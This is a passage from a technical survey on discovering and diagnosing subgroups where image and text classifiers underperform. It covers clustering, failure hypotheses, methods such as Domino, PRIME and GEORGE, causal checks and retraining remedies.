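A rare subgroup may be too small to form a cluster. If 1% of a class's images show flooded fields, a test set with 200 images of the class will contain about two. Giving two images their own centre would do little to lower the k-means objective, and a density-based method with a minimum cluster size of ten can't return them as a cluster. Even if someone found both images and the model had misclassified them, the Wilson interval for its accuracy on such images would run from 0% to 66%. A test set would need about 1,570 images of the class to have a 95% chance of including at least ten that show flooded fields.

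The test set may also contain no images of a weak subgroup. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the class's population will be missing from a test set with 100 images of the class 37% of the time, and from one with 300 images 5% of the time.

Dataset builders sometimes remove a subgroup on purpose. For *EuroSAT*, Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017) chose satellite images with little cloud, then checked all 27,000 patches by hand and discarded those full of snow or ice. This was sensible, since snow can hide an industrial building. They also included images from every part of the year, and kept those with odd colours so that a classifier would learn to handle them. But all the images come from around European cities. Their best network labelled 98.57% of its test images correctly, but that figure doesn't measure its accuracy on snow-covered fields or farmland in Africa. Clustering EuroSAT can't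 reveal a weakness on either, because the dataset has no images of them.

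## Can people or language models say what a slice has in common?

Clustering labels a weak slice only with a number, so someone has to describe the slice in words before anyone can act on it. This description, called a failure hypothesis, states which group the model does badly on, for example "the model misses stop signs in snow". A company testing a driverless car could then collect more photographs of snowy roads, or keep the car off snowy roads. If the hypothesis is wrong, the company wastes its effort and the real weakness remains. The "climate conditions or seasons" reading of the two cropland slices is a failure hypothesis that nobody has tested.

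### An experiment with 15 readers

In most papers on slice discovery, the researchers look at a few images from each slice and describe what they see. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked other people to describe the slices, then checked whether the model did badly on images that fit the descriptions.

The team trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in COCO photographs and chose five classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each class they took four slices from each of three sources, which made 60 slices. Two sources, Domino and PlaneSpot, use the model's errors to form slices. The third was a baseline that drew misclassified images at random.

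The 15 participants were students with some experience of machine learning. Each described 12 slices without knowing which source the slices came from, and three people described each slice, giving 180 descriptions in total. Participants first looked at 40 random images of the class. For each slice, they then saw 20 images, with a red border around those the model had got wrong. They wrote one description to fit as many of the 20 as possible, marked the images that fitted it and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

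To check a description, the researchers had CLIP rank the test images of the class by how well they matched it. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that did match. For comparison, they used the 100 images that best matched a plain prompt such as "a photo of broccoli". They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the comparison images. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and left out the rest.

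| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Average number of the 20 images that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino did significantly better than the baseline (p < 0.001). PlaneSpot's lead over the baseline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), although participants found its slices about as easy to describe as Domino's. Even in the baseline, where participants saw only a random handful of mistakes, they named a real weakness about a third of the time.

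Johnson and colleagues found no sign that a description is more reliable when it fits more of the images in a slice. For the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the correlation between the number of images that fitted a description and the size of the accuracy gap was 0.08. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. With about 85 hypotheses, a weak correlation of up to about 0.3 is still possible, but a strong one is very unlikely.

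The researchers suspect that the methods themselves are the cause. Both search for groups with many errors, so they can return the mistakes from a group that the model usually handles well, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. A description can then fit the slice perfectly even though the model does well on most images that match the description.

The readers also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices (25%), such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. Two of the three agreed on 18 slices, and all three differed on the other 12. Even these figures are generous, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators judged that they meant the same thing. Of the 120 pairs of descriptions, 48 met that standard, but both annotators judged only 26 to be equivalent.

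A slice may mix several weaknesses, so different descriptions of it can all be correct. In a pilot study with freer instructions, participants often named two groups at once, such as giraffes in silhouette and giraffes beside a striped animal. So it makes sense to have two or three people describe a slice independently and to test each distinct description rather than vote for one.

### How reliable are these percentages?

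The share of correct hypotheses depends heavily on how one finds the images to test them. Johnson and colleagues repeated the check in two other ways:

| Test images | Compared with | Random mistakes | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description | Images closest to the class name | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Closest to the description | The whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
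| Closer to the description than to the class name | The whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

CLIP tends to pick clear, typical pictures of an object. The model detected 88% of the broccoli in CLIP's comparison sample, but only 58% of all the broccoli in the test set. Comparing a description's images with the whole class therefore makes the described group look easier than it is. The third method favours less typical images, so it makes the group look harder than it is. Domino came first and the baseline last every time, so the ranking is fairly secure, but the figure of 73% correct could just as well have been 53% or 89%.

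Many of the individual verdicts are also unreliable. If the model's accuracy on a described group is 60%, an estimate from 15 images has a standard error of about 13 points, more than half of the 20-point threshold. The significance tests treat the hypotheses as independent, but up to three hypotheses describe the same slice, and all 20 slices from each source come from the same five classes. The p-values therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

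The study covers one model and everyday objects. Its participants were computer science students, and a radiologist looking at X-rays might recognise patterns that a student would miss. Participants saw only 20 images from each slice, and several wanted to look up other images to check their descriptions.

Both methods use the model's errors, so the results may not carry over to plain k-means. A k-means cluster isn't biased towards mistakes, which removes one reason a description that fits the cluster might mislead. The description could still mislead if the images have several things in common and only one matters to the model, or if it also fits many images in other clusters, where the model does well.

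### Matching a slice to a phrase

Domino can also name its slices automatically. CLIP converts phrases as well as images into vectors, and places a phrase near the images it describes. Eyuboglu and colleagues compile a list of thousands of candidate phrases and convert each to a vector t. They then calculate the average image vector of the slice and of its most common class, and pick the phrase with the highest score:

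score(t) = t · (average of the slice − average of the class)

Subtracting the class average from the slice average removes what the slice shares with the rest of its class. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, one for how much an image looks like a car and one for how snowy it is. A slice of cars in snow might average (0.9, 0.5), and the whole class of cars (0.9, 0.1). Without the subtraction, "car" (1, 0) scores 0.9 and "snow" (0, 1) scores 0.5. After the subtraction, "car" scores 0 and "snow" scores 0.4.

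On photographs with planted weak slices, Domino ranked the slice's name or a synonym first for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of correlated slices and 39.0% of mislabelled ones. The name was in the top ten for 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7% respectively. Some of the misses probably come from slices that Domino never found, rather than from bad naming. But the planted slices had short names, whereas a real weakness may need a longer description, and Domino can't suggest a phrase that isn't on its list.

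Domino returns the best-scoring phrase even if no candidate fits. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) applied Domino to an animal classifier. Its suggestions for slices of foxes included the plausible "the desert" and "the arctic", but also "oil shale" and "the titanic sinking". For cats, they included "two dogs" and "the gardener".

Even a phrase that fits a slice may have nothing to do with the failure. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) tested this with a model that labels each pixel of a street scene. The model had learned from images taken in clear daylight, and the test images included fog, rain, snow and night. The team split the images into easy and hard sets by the model's confidence and clustered each set separately. They then looked for sentences that matched a hard cluster but not the most similar easy one. They counted a sentence as a real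 failure description if the model's average score on the images that matched it was below the overall average by a set margin.

All four versions of the method chose a sentence about fog. It described the images correctly, but the model didn't do quite badly enough in fog to meet the margin. The model did meet it at night, but only the simplest version, which takes the sentences that best fit a hard cluster, found night. The other three compare hard clusters with easy ones, and they missed night because the nearest easy clusters also contained night images. Subtracting what two groups share can therefore remove the real cause if that cause makes only some of the affected images hard.

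The list of candidate sentences matters too. One list mostly named objects, such as a bus or a bridge, and was too crude to describe many of the hard clusters. A longer list written by a language model was too fine-grained. It contained near-duplicates such as "taken at night" and "mesmerizing moonlight", so three sentences per cluster could cover only a small part of the list.

A current model that takes images as input can write a description without choosing from a list, and would be unlikely to suggest "oil shale" for a group of foxes. This would improve the wording but would not remove the problem that Johnson and colleagues found, where a description fits the images well but the model being tested performs well on the group it describes.

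### Do nearby images share attributes?

Rezaei and colleagues trace bad descriptions back to the clustering itself. They argue that closeness in the latent space is a poor guide to which attributes images share. They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as hair colour and glasses. They measured the distance between pairs of images in CLIP's latent space:

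| Attributes the two images share | Average distance | Chance of being farther apart than a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 9.49 | 50% |
| At least 3 | 9.23 | 42% |
| At least 5 | 8.89 | 34% |
| At least 7 | 8.32 | 25% |

They also found the 50 nearest neighbours of each of several random images. On average, only 2.9 attributes were present in at least 80% of these neighbours. Yet for a typical image, they could have chosen 50 others that all shared about 7.6 attributes with it. On a collection of bird photographs with 312 attributes, the figures were 1.5 and 12.3.

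If a model fails on one combination of attributes, such as young men with blond hair and glasses, a cluster is unlikely to contain exactly those images. It will also include other people, so the description will be vague or wrong.

The experiment doesn't show that clusters are meaningless, though. Images that share more attributes are closer on average, and their chance of being farther apart than a random pair falls from 50% to 25% as they share more. The test of neighbours is also one-sided, because it compares ordinary neighbours with a group chosen to share as many attributes as possible. Finally, the tests count all attributes equally, but one that changes the whole picture, such as snow on the ground, could clearly separate two groups even if dozens of smaller ones didn't.

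### Starting from named attributes

The alternative that Rezaei and colleagues propose is to name things first and look for failures afterwards. Their method, PRIME, starts with a tagging network that lists what it recognises in each image, such as "grass", "zoo" or "black". For each class it discards rare tags and then tries every combination of up to four of the others. In the team's main experiment, it reported a combination if it met three conditions:

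- At least 30 images had all of the tags.
- The model's accuracy on those images was at least 30 points below its accuracy on the class.
- Dropping any one tag raised the accuracy, by at least 10 points for a pair of tags, 5 for three tags and 2.5 for four.

The last condition keeps irrelevant words out of the description. For example, the classifier recognised 86% of apes overall but only 42% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". On images that PRIME hadn't searched, it scored 41% with all three tags, 55–56% for each pair and 69–73% for each single tag. A description with just one of the tags would have left most of the drop in accuracy unexplained.

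A search like this can easily turn up chance results. With 100 tags there are about 4.1 million combinations of up to four, though most have too few images to qualify. The check on separate images is therefore essential. Of the 132 combinations PRIME found in a collection of 17 kinds of animal, 86% still had an accuracy at least 25 points below that of their class on unseen images.

PRIME inherits the tagger's mistakes and blind spots. In a check on 100 butterfly photographs, about 87% of the tags the tagger assigned were correct, and it found about 82% of those it should have. A correct tag can also be ambiguous. One of the combinations was a fox in a zoo with something white, which could be either the fox or another object. PRIME would miss unusual sensor noise or a subtle texture in lung tissue if the tagger had no tag for it.

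*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) goes further and fixes the list of attributes in advance. Engineers who want to show that a system is safe often write down the conditions in which it has to work, called its operational design domain. For a pedestrian detector, the list might include age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. CLIP labels each image with these attributes, and a search algorithm looks for single attributes and pairs with high error rates.

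CLIP's labels contain errors, which make a weak group look better than it is. If some of the people whom CLIP labels as wearing hats are bareheaded, their results dilute the error rate. The method corrects for this. Let e₁ be the error rate on images that CLIP labels "hat" and e₀ the rate on all the others. Let p be the share of "hat" labels that are right, and q the share of the other images that really show no hat. If CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the error rate on real hats is

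e = (q·e₁ − (1 − p)·e₀) / (p + q − 1)

If the observed rates are 33% and 4%, p is 60% and q is 98%, the correction raises the 33% rate to 53%. The team estimated the accuracy of CLIP's labels by having people check 60 images per attribute.

They tried the method on a general image classifier, which recognised a person in 94.4% of 202,599 CelebA photographs. All seven of the worst groups involved hats, and the classifier had often labelled pictures of people "artifact". For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. CLIP's labels alone gave an estimate of 38%, which the correction raised to 61%. But the correction can overshoot. For people in hats without beards, it raised the estimate from 33% to 69%, when the true rate was 51%. One likely reason is that the two networks' mistakes are related, since a dark or blurred photograph is hard for both.

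This method gives every weak group a name that an engineer can act on, but, as Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge, it finds weaknesses only in the attributes on the list. They ran Domino on the same photographs, and its worst slice contained 64% of all the classifier's mistakes but overlapped little with the hat groups. The slice's description was too general to tell whether it included a weakness that wasn't on the list or was a mixture of many.

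The concept bottleneck models mentioned earlier build the names into the classifier, because they choose a label only from the named attributes, called concepts, that they predict. *CB-SLICE* uses this to find out which concepts are involved in a mistake:

1. It changes each predicted concept in turn and keeps the concepts that alter the final label most.
2. It clusters the misclassified images by the model's predictions for these concepts.
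3. It names each cluster after the concepts whose change would most affect which cluster an image belongs to.

One can also check whether the model predicted each named concept correctly. In one cluster, the model wrongly predicted that land birds were "medium size" and then classified them as waterbirds. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized were waterbirds. A watery background, the usual explanation for such mistakes, couldn't explain them alone, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In other clusters, the model predicted every concept correctly but still chose the wrong label, typically when the combination of concepts was rare in training.

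On four datasets, the method's precision-at-10 was 0.78 to 1.00 on concept bottleneck models, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino and 0.05 to 0.21 for k-means. The comparison puts k-means at a disadvantage because it clusters correct predictions too, while the planted groups are concentrated among the mistakes. K-means also used a k chosen by silhouette score, which can be too small to separate a rare group.

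*CB-SLICE* is closer to a causal explanation than the other methods because it changes the concepts and observes the effect. But it explains only the concept bottleneck model. If the classifier in use is an ordinary network, a bottleneck model trained on the same data may fail for different reasons. The method also needs training images labelled with all the relevant concepts. If the real cause is not among them, the method can only describe the failure using other concepts, and that wrong description could look convincing.

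All three methods start from words, so they work best when somebody can already guess which attributes might matter. Clustering can find a group nobody thought of, such as the X-rays with heart-monitor cables. A reasonable approach is to use both, starting with an attribute search for the known risks and then adding to the search any new attribute that a person notices in the clusters.

### Asking a person about one example at a time

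People can often tell whether two mistakes are of the same kind before they can define the kind. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses this ability. In one of its examples, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is farther north than London, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. An algorithm could then pick out another mistake, in which GPT-5 answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, and ask a person whether it belongs with the first.

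After each answer, the algorithm retrains a small classifier that predicts which examples belong to the slice. It then shows the person another example, usually the one with the least certain prediction. The final classifier can sort thousands of new examples, even if the person never writes down a definition.

The team tested this on online comments, using feature vectors from the language model Llama 3.1 and existing labels instead of a live annotator. For a slice called "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 of the 12,504 available answers. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, needed only a few hundred answers. With a simpler classifier, results for "disagree" and "sad" hardly improved within the first 1,000 answers, probably because no particular words mark such comments.

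Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, answering "no" every time would score 80%. The experiment also used slices that people had already defined, so it shows how little effort it takes to find the members of a known group, but not whether the procedure would discover a new one. A live annotator might also revise their idea of the group as new examples appear, whereas stored labels are fixed.

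### Building the whole group

Testing a hypothesis such as "the model does badly on reviews about a hotel's location" requires finding all such reviews, including those in clusters other than the one that suggested the hypothesis. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) show in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* that this is hard to do with keywords. Searching for "location" found only 6% of the relevant hotel reviews. A longer set of patterns, which they wrote after reading 30% of those reviews, found 65%.

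Their tool, SemSlicer, turns the hypothesis into a yes-or-no question and has a language model answer it for every text in the dataset. They tested it on 26 groups whose true members were known, measuring the result by the F1 score. If P is the share of selected texts that belong to the group and R the share of the group that the tool selects, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The simplest version, which gives the model a question and no examples, averaged 63.0%. Adding eight labelled examples and letting a person edit the question raised the average to 75.9%. The team estimated that one group in a dataset of 6,000 comments would cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with $432 for paid annotators.

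An imperfect group can still reveal a weakness. The classifiers under test did significantly worse on seven of the 26 groups, and SemSlicer's versions of the groups revealed all seven, including comments about women, for which the F1 score never exceeded 43%. SemSlicer also produced one false alarm, on hate-speech examples about gay people. The true accuracy was 70.6%, but on SemSlicer's version of the group it was 63.8%, low enough to look like a weakness. Checking a sample of the labels by hand is therefore worthwhile before acting on a small gap. The language models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably select the groups more accurately.

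### Testing a failure hypothesis

The tench photographs described earlier, and the retrieved images in the 15-person study, were tests of hypotheses on examples from outside the slice. The same test works for a slice from k-means:

1. Write the hypothesis as a rule that another person could apply. When Johnson and colleagues checked "people feeding a giraffe", they required a person in the picture and food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. People standing near a giraffe with no food didn't count, and neither did a giraffe eating with nobody in the picture. "Far away" or "small" needs a similar definition.
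2. Decide how large a gap would matter, before seeing any results.
3. Collect new examples of the class that match the rule and new ones that don't, from the same source and without looking at the model's predictions.
4. Run the model on both groups and compare the accuracies, with an interval for the difference.
5. Remove or change one part of the description at a time and measure again.

For step 3, the safest way is to draw random images of the class and sort them into those that match the rule and those that don't. If matching images are too rare for that, one has to search for them, and a search engine may favour clear, typical pictures. Using the same kind of search for both groups reduces this bias but may not eliminate it.

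A description can also be tested on generated images. Rezaei and colleagues had an image generator make 50 pictures for each of several descriptions, and the classifier did worse on average on pictures from failure descriptions than on pictures from descriptions of easy groups. But a generator may also change the lighting, background or style, so poor results on its pictures are weaker evidence than poor results on photographs.

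It also helps to look for counterexamples while writing the hypothesis. People tend to search for cases that support their idea, and many search tools encourage this by showing the most similar images. Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that look for counterexamples instead. For "stop signs in snow", a counterexample would be a snowy stop sign that the model recognises. If counterexamples are easy to find, the description is probably too broad.

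Suppose an analyst tests this hypothesis on 200 photographs of stop signs in snow and 200 without snow. The model recognises 140 of the first group (70%) and 170 of the second (85%). The difference is 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 23, so the model does do worse in snow. The analyst then separates the photographs by time of day:

| | With snow | Without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 108 of 120 (90%) | 162 of 180 (90%) |
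| Night | 32 of 80 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

Among photographs taken at the same time of day, snow makes no difference to the model's accuracy. The snowy photographs score lower because more of them were taken at night, so collecting more pictures of snow in daylight would probably not help. The new hypothesis, that the model misses stop signs at night, is still uncertain because only 20 of the night photographs have no snow, and the interval for the model's accuracy on them runs from 22% to 61%. The next step is to collect more photographs of stop signs at night on clear roads.

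## What makes a slice fail, and what can be done about it?

Confirming a failure hypothesis doesn't show why the model fails. A model that misses stop signs at night may have trained on too few night photographs, or the signs may be too dark for anyone to read. Adding night photographs to the training set would fix a shortage, but it wouldn't help if the signs are unreadable.

### Five causes and their signs

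Oakden-Rayner and colleagues link weak subgroups to rarity, poor labels, subtle distinguishing features and spurious correlates. A subgroup can also be weak because its test images come from conditions that the training images didn't cover, such as another hospital or season.

| Cause | Sign to look for | Test | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | Few training images of the class lie near the slice | Remove half of them, retrain and see whether the slice gets worse | Collect more, or give them more weight |
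| Spurious correlate | The slice lacks something common in the rest of the class | Add or remove that feature and rerun the model | Retrain on examples that break the pattern |
| Wrong or ambiguous labels | The model confidently gives the same other label | Have experts relabel a random sample | Correct the labels or redefine the class |
| Subtle features | People and other models struggle too | Compare several models, and ask experts what else they would need | Use better images, or restrict use |
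| New conditions | The recorded place, date or device differs from training | Check whether other classes also do worse there | Collect images from those conditions |

Counting the training images near a slice is easy, but the count means little without a comparison, such as the count around an accurate slice. Retraining without some of those images gives stronger evidence, as in the earlier experiment that removed most of the dolphins from a training set. If removing half of the nearby images barely changes the accuracy on a slice, adding more images like them probably won't help much.

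To check the labels, at least two experts should relabel a random sample from the slice, mixed with images from other slices, without seeing the original labels or the predictions. If they agree with each other but not with the original label, the label is probably wrong. If they disagree, the image or the class itself may be ambiguous. *Better, Not Just More* gives "wilderness" as an example of a class that is hard to define. Suppose the model gets 10 of a slice's 50 images right, and the experts find that 30 of the other 40 belong to the class the model predicted. Removing those 30 from the slice raises its accuracy from 20% to 50% (10 of 20) without any change to the model.

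If several models fail on the same slices, the task itself may be hard. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) compared the weakest 10% of slices across models. The overlap averaged 86% for four object detectors and 73% for models that locate people's limbs, but only 31% for three image classifiers. They attribute the high overlaps to difficult images and the low one to differences in training data. The limb models are weak evidence that difficult images are the cause, because they were different sizes of one design trained on the same images and would share any gaps in that data. Wrong test labels would also make every model appear to fail.

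A spurious correlate usually affects two classes. Models that rely on chest drains miss collapsed lungs in patients without drains and give false alarms for patients who have drains but no collapsed lung. Looking at images with borderline scores also helps reveal correlates. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to recognise shapes in data where about 60% of the images followed a pattern, such as squares being on the left. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, which didn't reveal the pattern. Of six images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left. Yet weak patterns like this one improved accuracy on test images that didn't follow them, so evidence that a model uses a correlate doesn't prove that the correlate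 causes its failures.

Recorded metadata can reveal a change of conditions between the training and test sets. Bissoto and colleagues describe each discovered group by the recorded attributes its members share, and an analyst can look for the same attributes in the training set.

### Does the attribute cause the errors?

The obvious attribute of a weak slice may not cause its errors, as with the stop signs in snow. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) tested for this in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, using 7,394 images from a driving simulator and a network they had trained to outline pedestrians and other objects. The simulator picks its pedestrians from a set of numbered 3D figures, and the network did worst on figures 9 and 23.

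The team asked how well the network would have done on a different figure in the same circumstances. They didn't edit any images. For each pedestrian in the smaller of two groups, they found the most similar pedestrian in the other group by distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of pixels, size and horizontal position. They discarded pairs that differed too much and averaged the difference in performance over the rest:

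matched gap = average of P(x) − P(y) over the matched pairs (x, y)

P is the intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 to 1. The table shows how far each of the four best values exceeds the two worst.

| Best figures | Lead over 9, all pedestrians | Lead over 9, matched | Lead over 23, all pedestrians | Lead over 23, matched |
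|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Matching almost eliminates the gap for figure 9, so its low score comes mostly from where and how it appears. Other figures also did badly in similar circumstances. The network scored 0.41 on the copies of figure 4 that matched a copy of figure 9, and 0.60 on the rest. Matching widens the gap for figure 23, so the cause is more likely something about the figure itself. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest generating more training images of figure 23 but not of figure 9. They didn't test this, and figure 8 did well with far less training data than figure 9.

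Matching can only rule out attributes that somebody recorded. If figure 23 appeared mostly in shadow and the records didn't include lighting, the matched gap would still be large. The study also left out every pedestrian the network missed completely, and measured performance on the training data. Yu and colleagues note that deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so we can learn much less from mistakes there about new images.

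Editing the image gives more direct evidence than matching. To test whether heart-monitor cables affect a model's diagnosis, an analyst can erase them from 50 X-rays and run the model again. Erasing any part of an image might confuse the model, so the analyst should also test the effect of erasing equally large areas elsewhere. If erasing the cables changes 20 predictions and erasing the other areas changes 3, the model is almost certainly using the cables.

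*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls edits that leave the correct label unchanged interventions. It explains that the extra information they provide is necessary because two causal explanations can fit the same training data, so the data alone can't always show which feature will remain reliable. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network that detects grass instead of cows. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, determining which feature matters requires either a picture of a cow somewhere else or someone who knows what a cow is.

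### GEORGE: training for the worst cluster

Clusters can guide the repair as well as the diagnosis. Sohoni and colleagues, whose clustering step appeared earlier, use it in a method called GEORGE:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the class labels.
2. Take the late-layer feature vectors of the training images and compress them with UMAP.
3. Cluster each class separately, splitting large clusters to find small ones inside them.
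4. Train a new classifier to do well on whichever cluster has the highest average loss.
5. Assign the validation images to the same clusters, and keep the version of the new classifier with the best accuracy on its worst cluster.

Step 4 uses group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO), which minimises

max over clusters c of (1/n_c) Σ ℓᵢ, summed over the images i in c

where n_c is the number of images in the cluster and ℓᵢ is the loss on image i. Ordinary training minimises the average over all images. If a cluster has 50 of 1,000 images, cutting its average loss from 2 to 1 lowers the overall average by only 0.05. If every other cluster is already below 1, the same change lowers GEORGE's objective by 1.

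The team tested GEORGE on data with known subgroups, but GEORGE didn't use the subgroup labels. "Worst" in the table refers to the worst known subgroup, which for skin lesions is the benign images without a coloured patch. The skin lesion figures are AUCs, and the rest are accuracies.

| Task | Worst, ordinary training | Worst, GEORGE | Overall, ordinary training | Overall, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
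| Land birds and waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Digits, with few 8s | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Blond celebrities | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| Skin lesions | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.957 | 0.927 |

On birds, GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subgroup by 13 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1.6. When the validation set contained more of the rare birds, accuracy on the worst subgroup reached 83.3%, over 22 points higher than with ordinary training and the same validation set. This suggests adding examples of a suspected weak group to the validation set as well as the training set.

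Even after the gain on blond celebrities, the model was still wrong on almost half of the blond men, its worst subgroup. GDRO with the true subgroup labels reached 89.3% accuracy on them, so the training method worked but the clusters were poor. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of its members were blond men. Features from the pre-trained network BiT gave much purer clusters and raised accuracy on blond men to 87.3%, though overall accuracy fell to 91.5%. On the other datasets, BiT features did worse than the classifier's own features.

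Poor clusters also make a repair look better than it is. After GEORGE's retraining, the model scored 70.8% on its worst cluster of celebrities but 53.7% on the worst real subgroup, a figure that someone without subgroup labels would not have seen.

Clustering was useful on the skin lesions, although retraining wasn't. The ordinary model's overall AUC was 0.957, but about half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch that makes them easy to recognise. Without those images the AUC was 0.922, and for benign lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose it was 0.875. If the overall figure is a weighted average, the AUC for images with patches must be about 0.99. This affects how a clinic should set the model's threshold, because if images with patches almost never cause false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 10% over all benign images means about 20% for benign images without patches.

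GDRO with the true subgroup labels didn't help these patients either, giving 0.923 without patches and 0.875 for the biopsied lesions. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish subgroups that are rare in training from those that are inherently hard because they resemble another class. Reweighting can fix the effects of rarity but can't add information that the images lack. The biopsied lesions seem to be inherently hard, since doctors couldn't diagnose them by eye.

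Reweighting can also help some subgroups and not others. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023) divided another set of skin images into 18 subgroups. Several forms of reweighting reduced the bias against one disadvantaged subgroup, but they didn't help another, and they lowered the average AUC.

### Retraining on the wrong groups

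A group on which a model does badly isn't necessarily the right group to use in retraining. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, based an experiment on the chest X-ray study by Olesen and colleagues, in which drains and cables explained much of a difference between the sexes. They selected X-rays so that pacemakers usually accompanied fluid around the lungs. The pattern held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test set, pacemakers and fluid were unrelated. They built similar datasets from digits, celebrity photographs and online comments.

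Reweighting the sexes to close the gap between them still leaves 80% to 95% of the training images following the pacemaker pattern, whatever the weights. Reweighting groups defined by both pacemaker and diagnosis can reduce that share to 50%, at which point a pacemaker no longer predicts the diagnosis.

The table gives averages over the four datasets and two reweighting methods. The accuracy and the gap are for the attribute that played the role of sex in each dataset.

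| Groups used in retraining | Accuracy, worse-off group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The attribute that showed the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Correlate and class | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Correlate and class, with noise in half of the group labels | 74.1% | 5.6 points |

Using the group that showed the gap did no better than using random groups, and across all methods it lowered the overall AUC in 10 of 16 experiments. Even very noisy groups helped if they followed the spurious correlate, which may explain how GEORGE improved on ordinary training despite impure clusters. An analyst should therefore find out what causes the errors before retraining on a cluster. The experiments covered only spurious correlates, so they don't show whether the same holds for rare or mislabelled subgroups.

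### Did repairing one slice damage others?

Chen and colleagues tested directly whether a repair had side effects. Their tool describes images by tags, and they chose a slice of white, sitting teddy bears that a bear classifier often got wrong. They then trained the classifier further on 20 new images of such bears.

| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
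| Slices that shared one of the tags | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Slices that shared neither tag | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The repair helped related slices and harmed unrelated ones, probably because the model overfitted to the 20 images. Mixing ordinary images into the extra training would be a sensible precaution. The improvement is uncertain because the slice may have been small. If it had 16 images, the model went from 8 correct answers to 14, and the interval for its new accuracy runs from 64% to 97%.

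In a larger test, the team added 500 training images chosen from the weakest slices. Accuracy on a separate test set rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, while adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%. More than half of the gain therefore came from having more data. These are overall figures, so accuracy on some slices could still have fallen.

Zhang and colleagues repaired an object detector that struggled with bicycles partly hidden by a person. Extra training on all bicycle images raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6 out of 100. Giving more weight to images that matched the slice raised it to 33.6. They don't report scores for other kinds of object, so the repair may have made the detector worse at detecting those.

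On blond celebrities, the discovery methods Domino and FACTS both had a precision-at-10 of 0.90, but retraining with Domino's slices gave 82.7% accuracy on the worst subgroup, compared with 60.0% with FACTS's slices. Precision-at-10 covers only ten examples from a slice, which is enough to suggest a hypothesis, but retraining uses the whole slice.

In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) clustered skin photographs and mammograms by appearance, then used the clusters instead of recorded age, sex or skin type in six training methods designed to reduce disparities. The AUC of the worst recorded group improved for five of the six methods, and the best method's score rose from 0.851 to 0.869. Two of the six still did worse than ordinary training, which scored 0.821.

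Masroor and colleagues offer a proof that training for the worst cluster protects recorded groups. If a group is made up of whole clusters, its average loss can't exceed that of the worst cluster. But on one set of skin images, every cluster was at least 30% men and at least 30% women, so the proof doesn't apply to either sex there. After retraining, they report results by recorded group and not by cluster, so the results don't show whether any cluster became worse.

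Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, which *Peel, Don't Whack* calls the Whac-a-Mole effect. A model that can no longer use drains might start using cables. *AIA²* (2026) repeats the search for slices during training to account for changing weaknesses.

### Remedies other than reweighting

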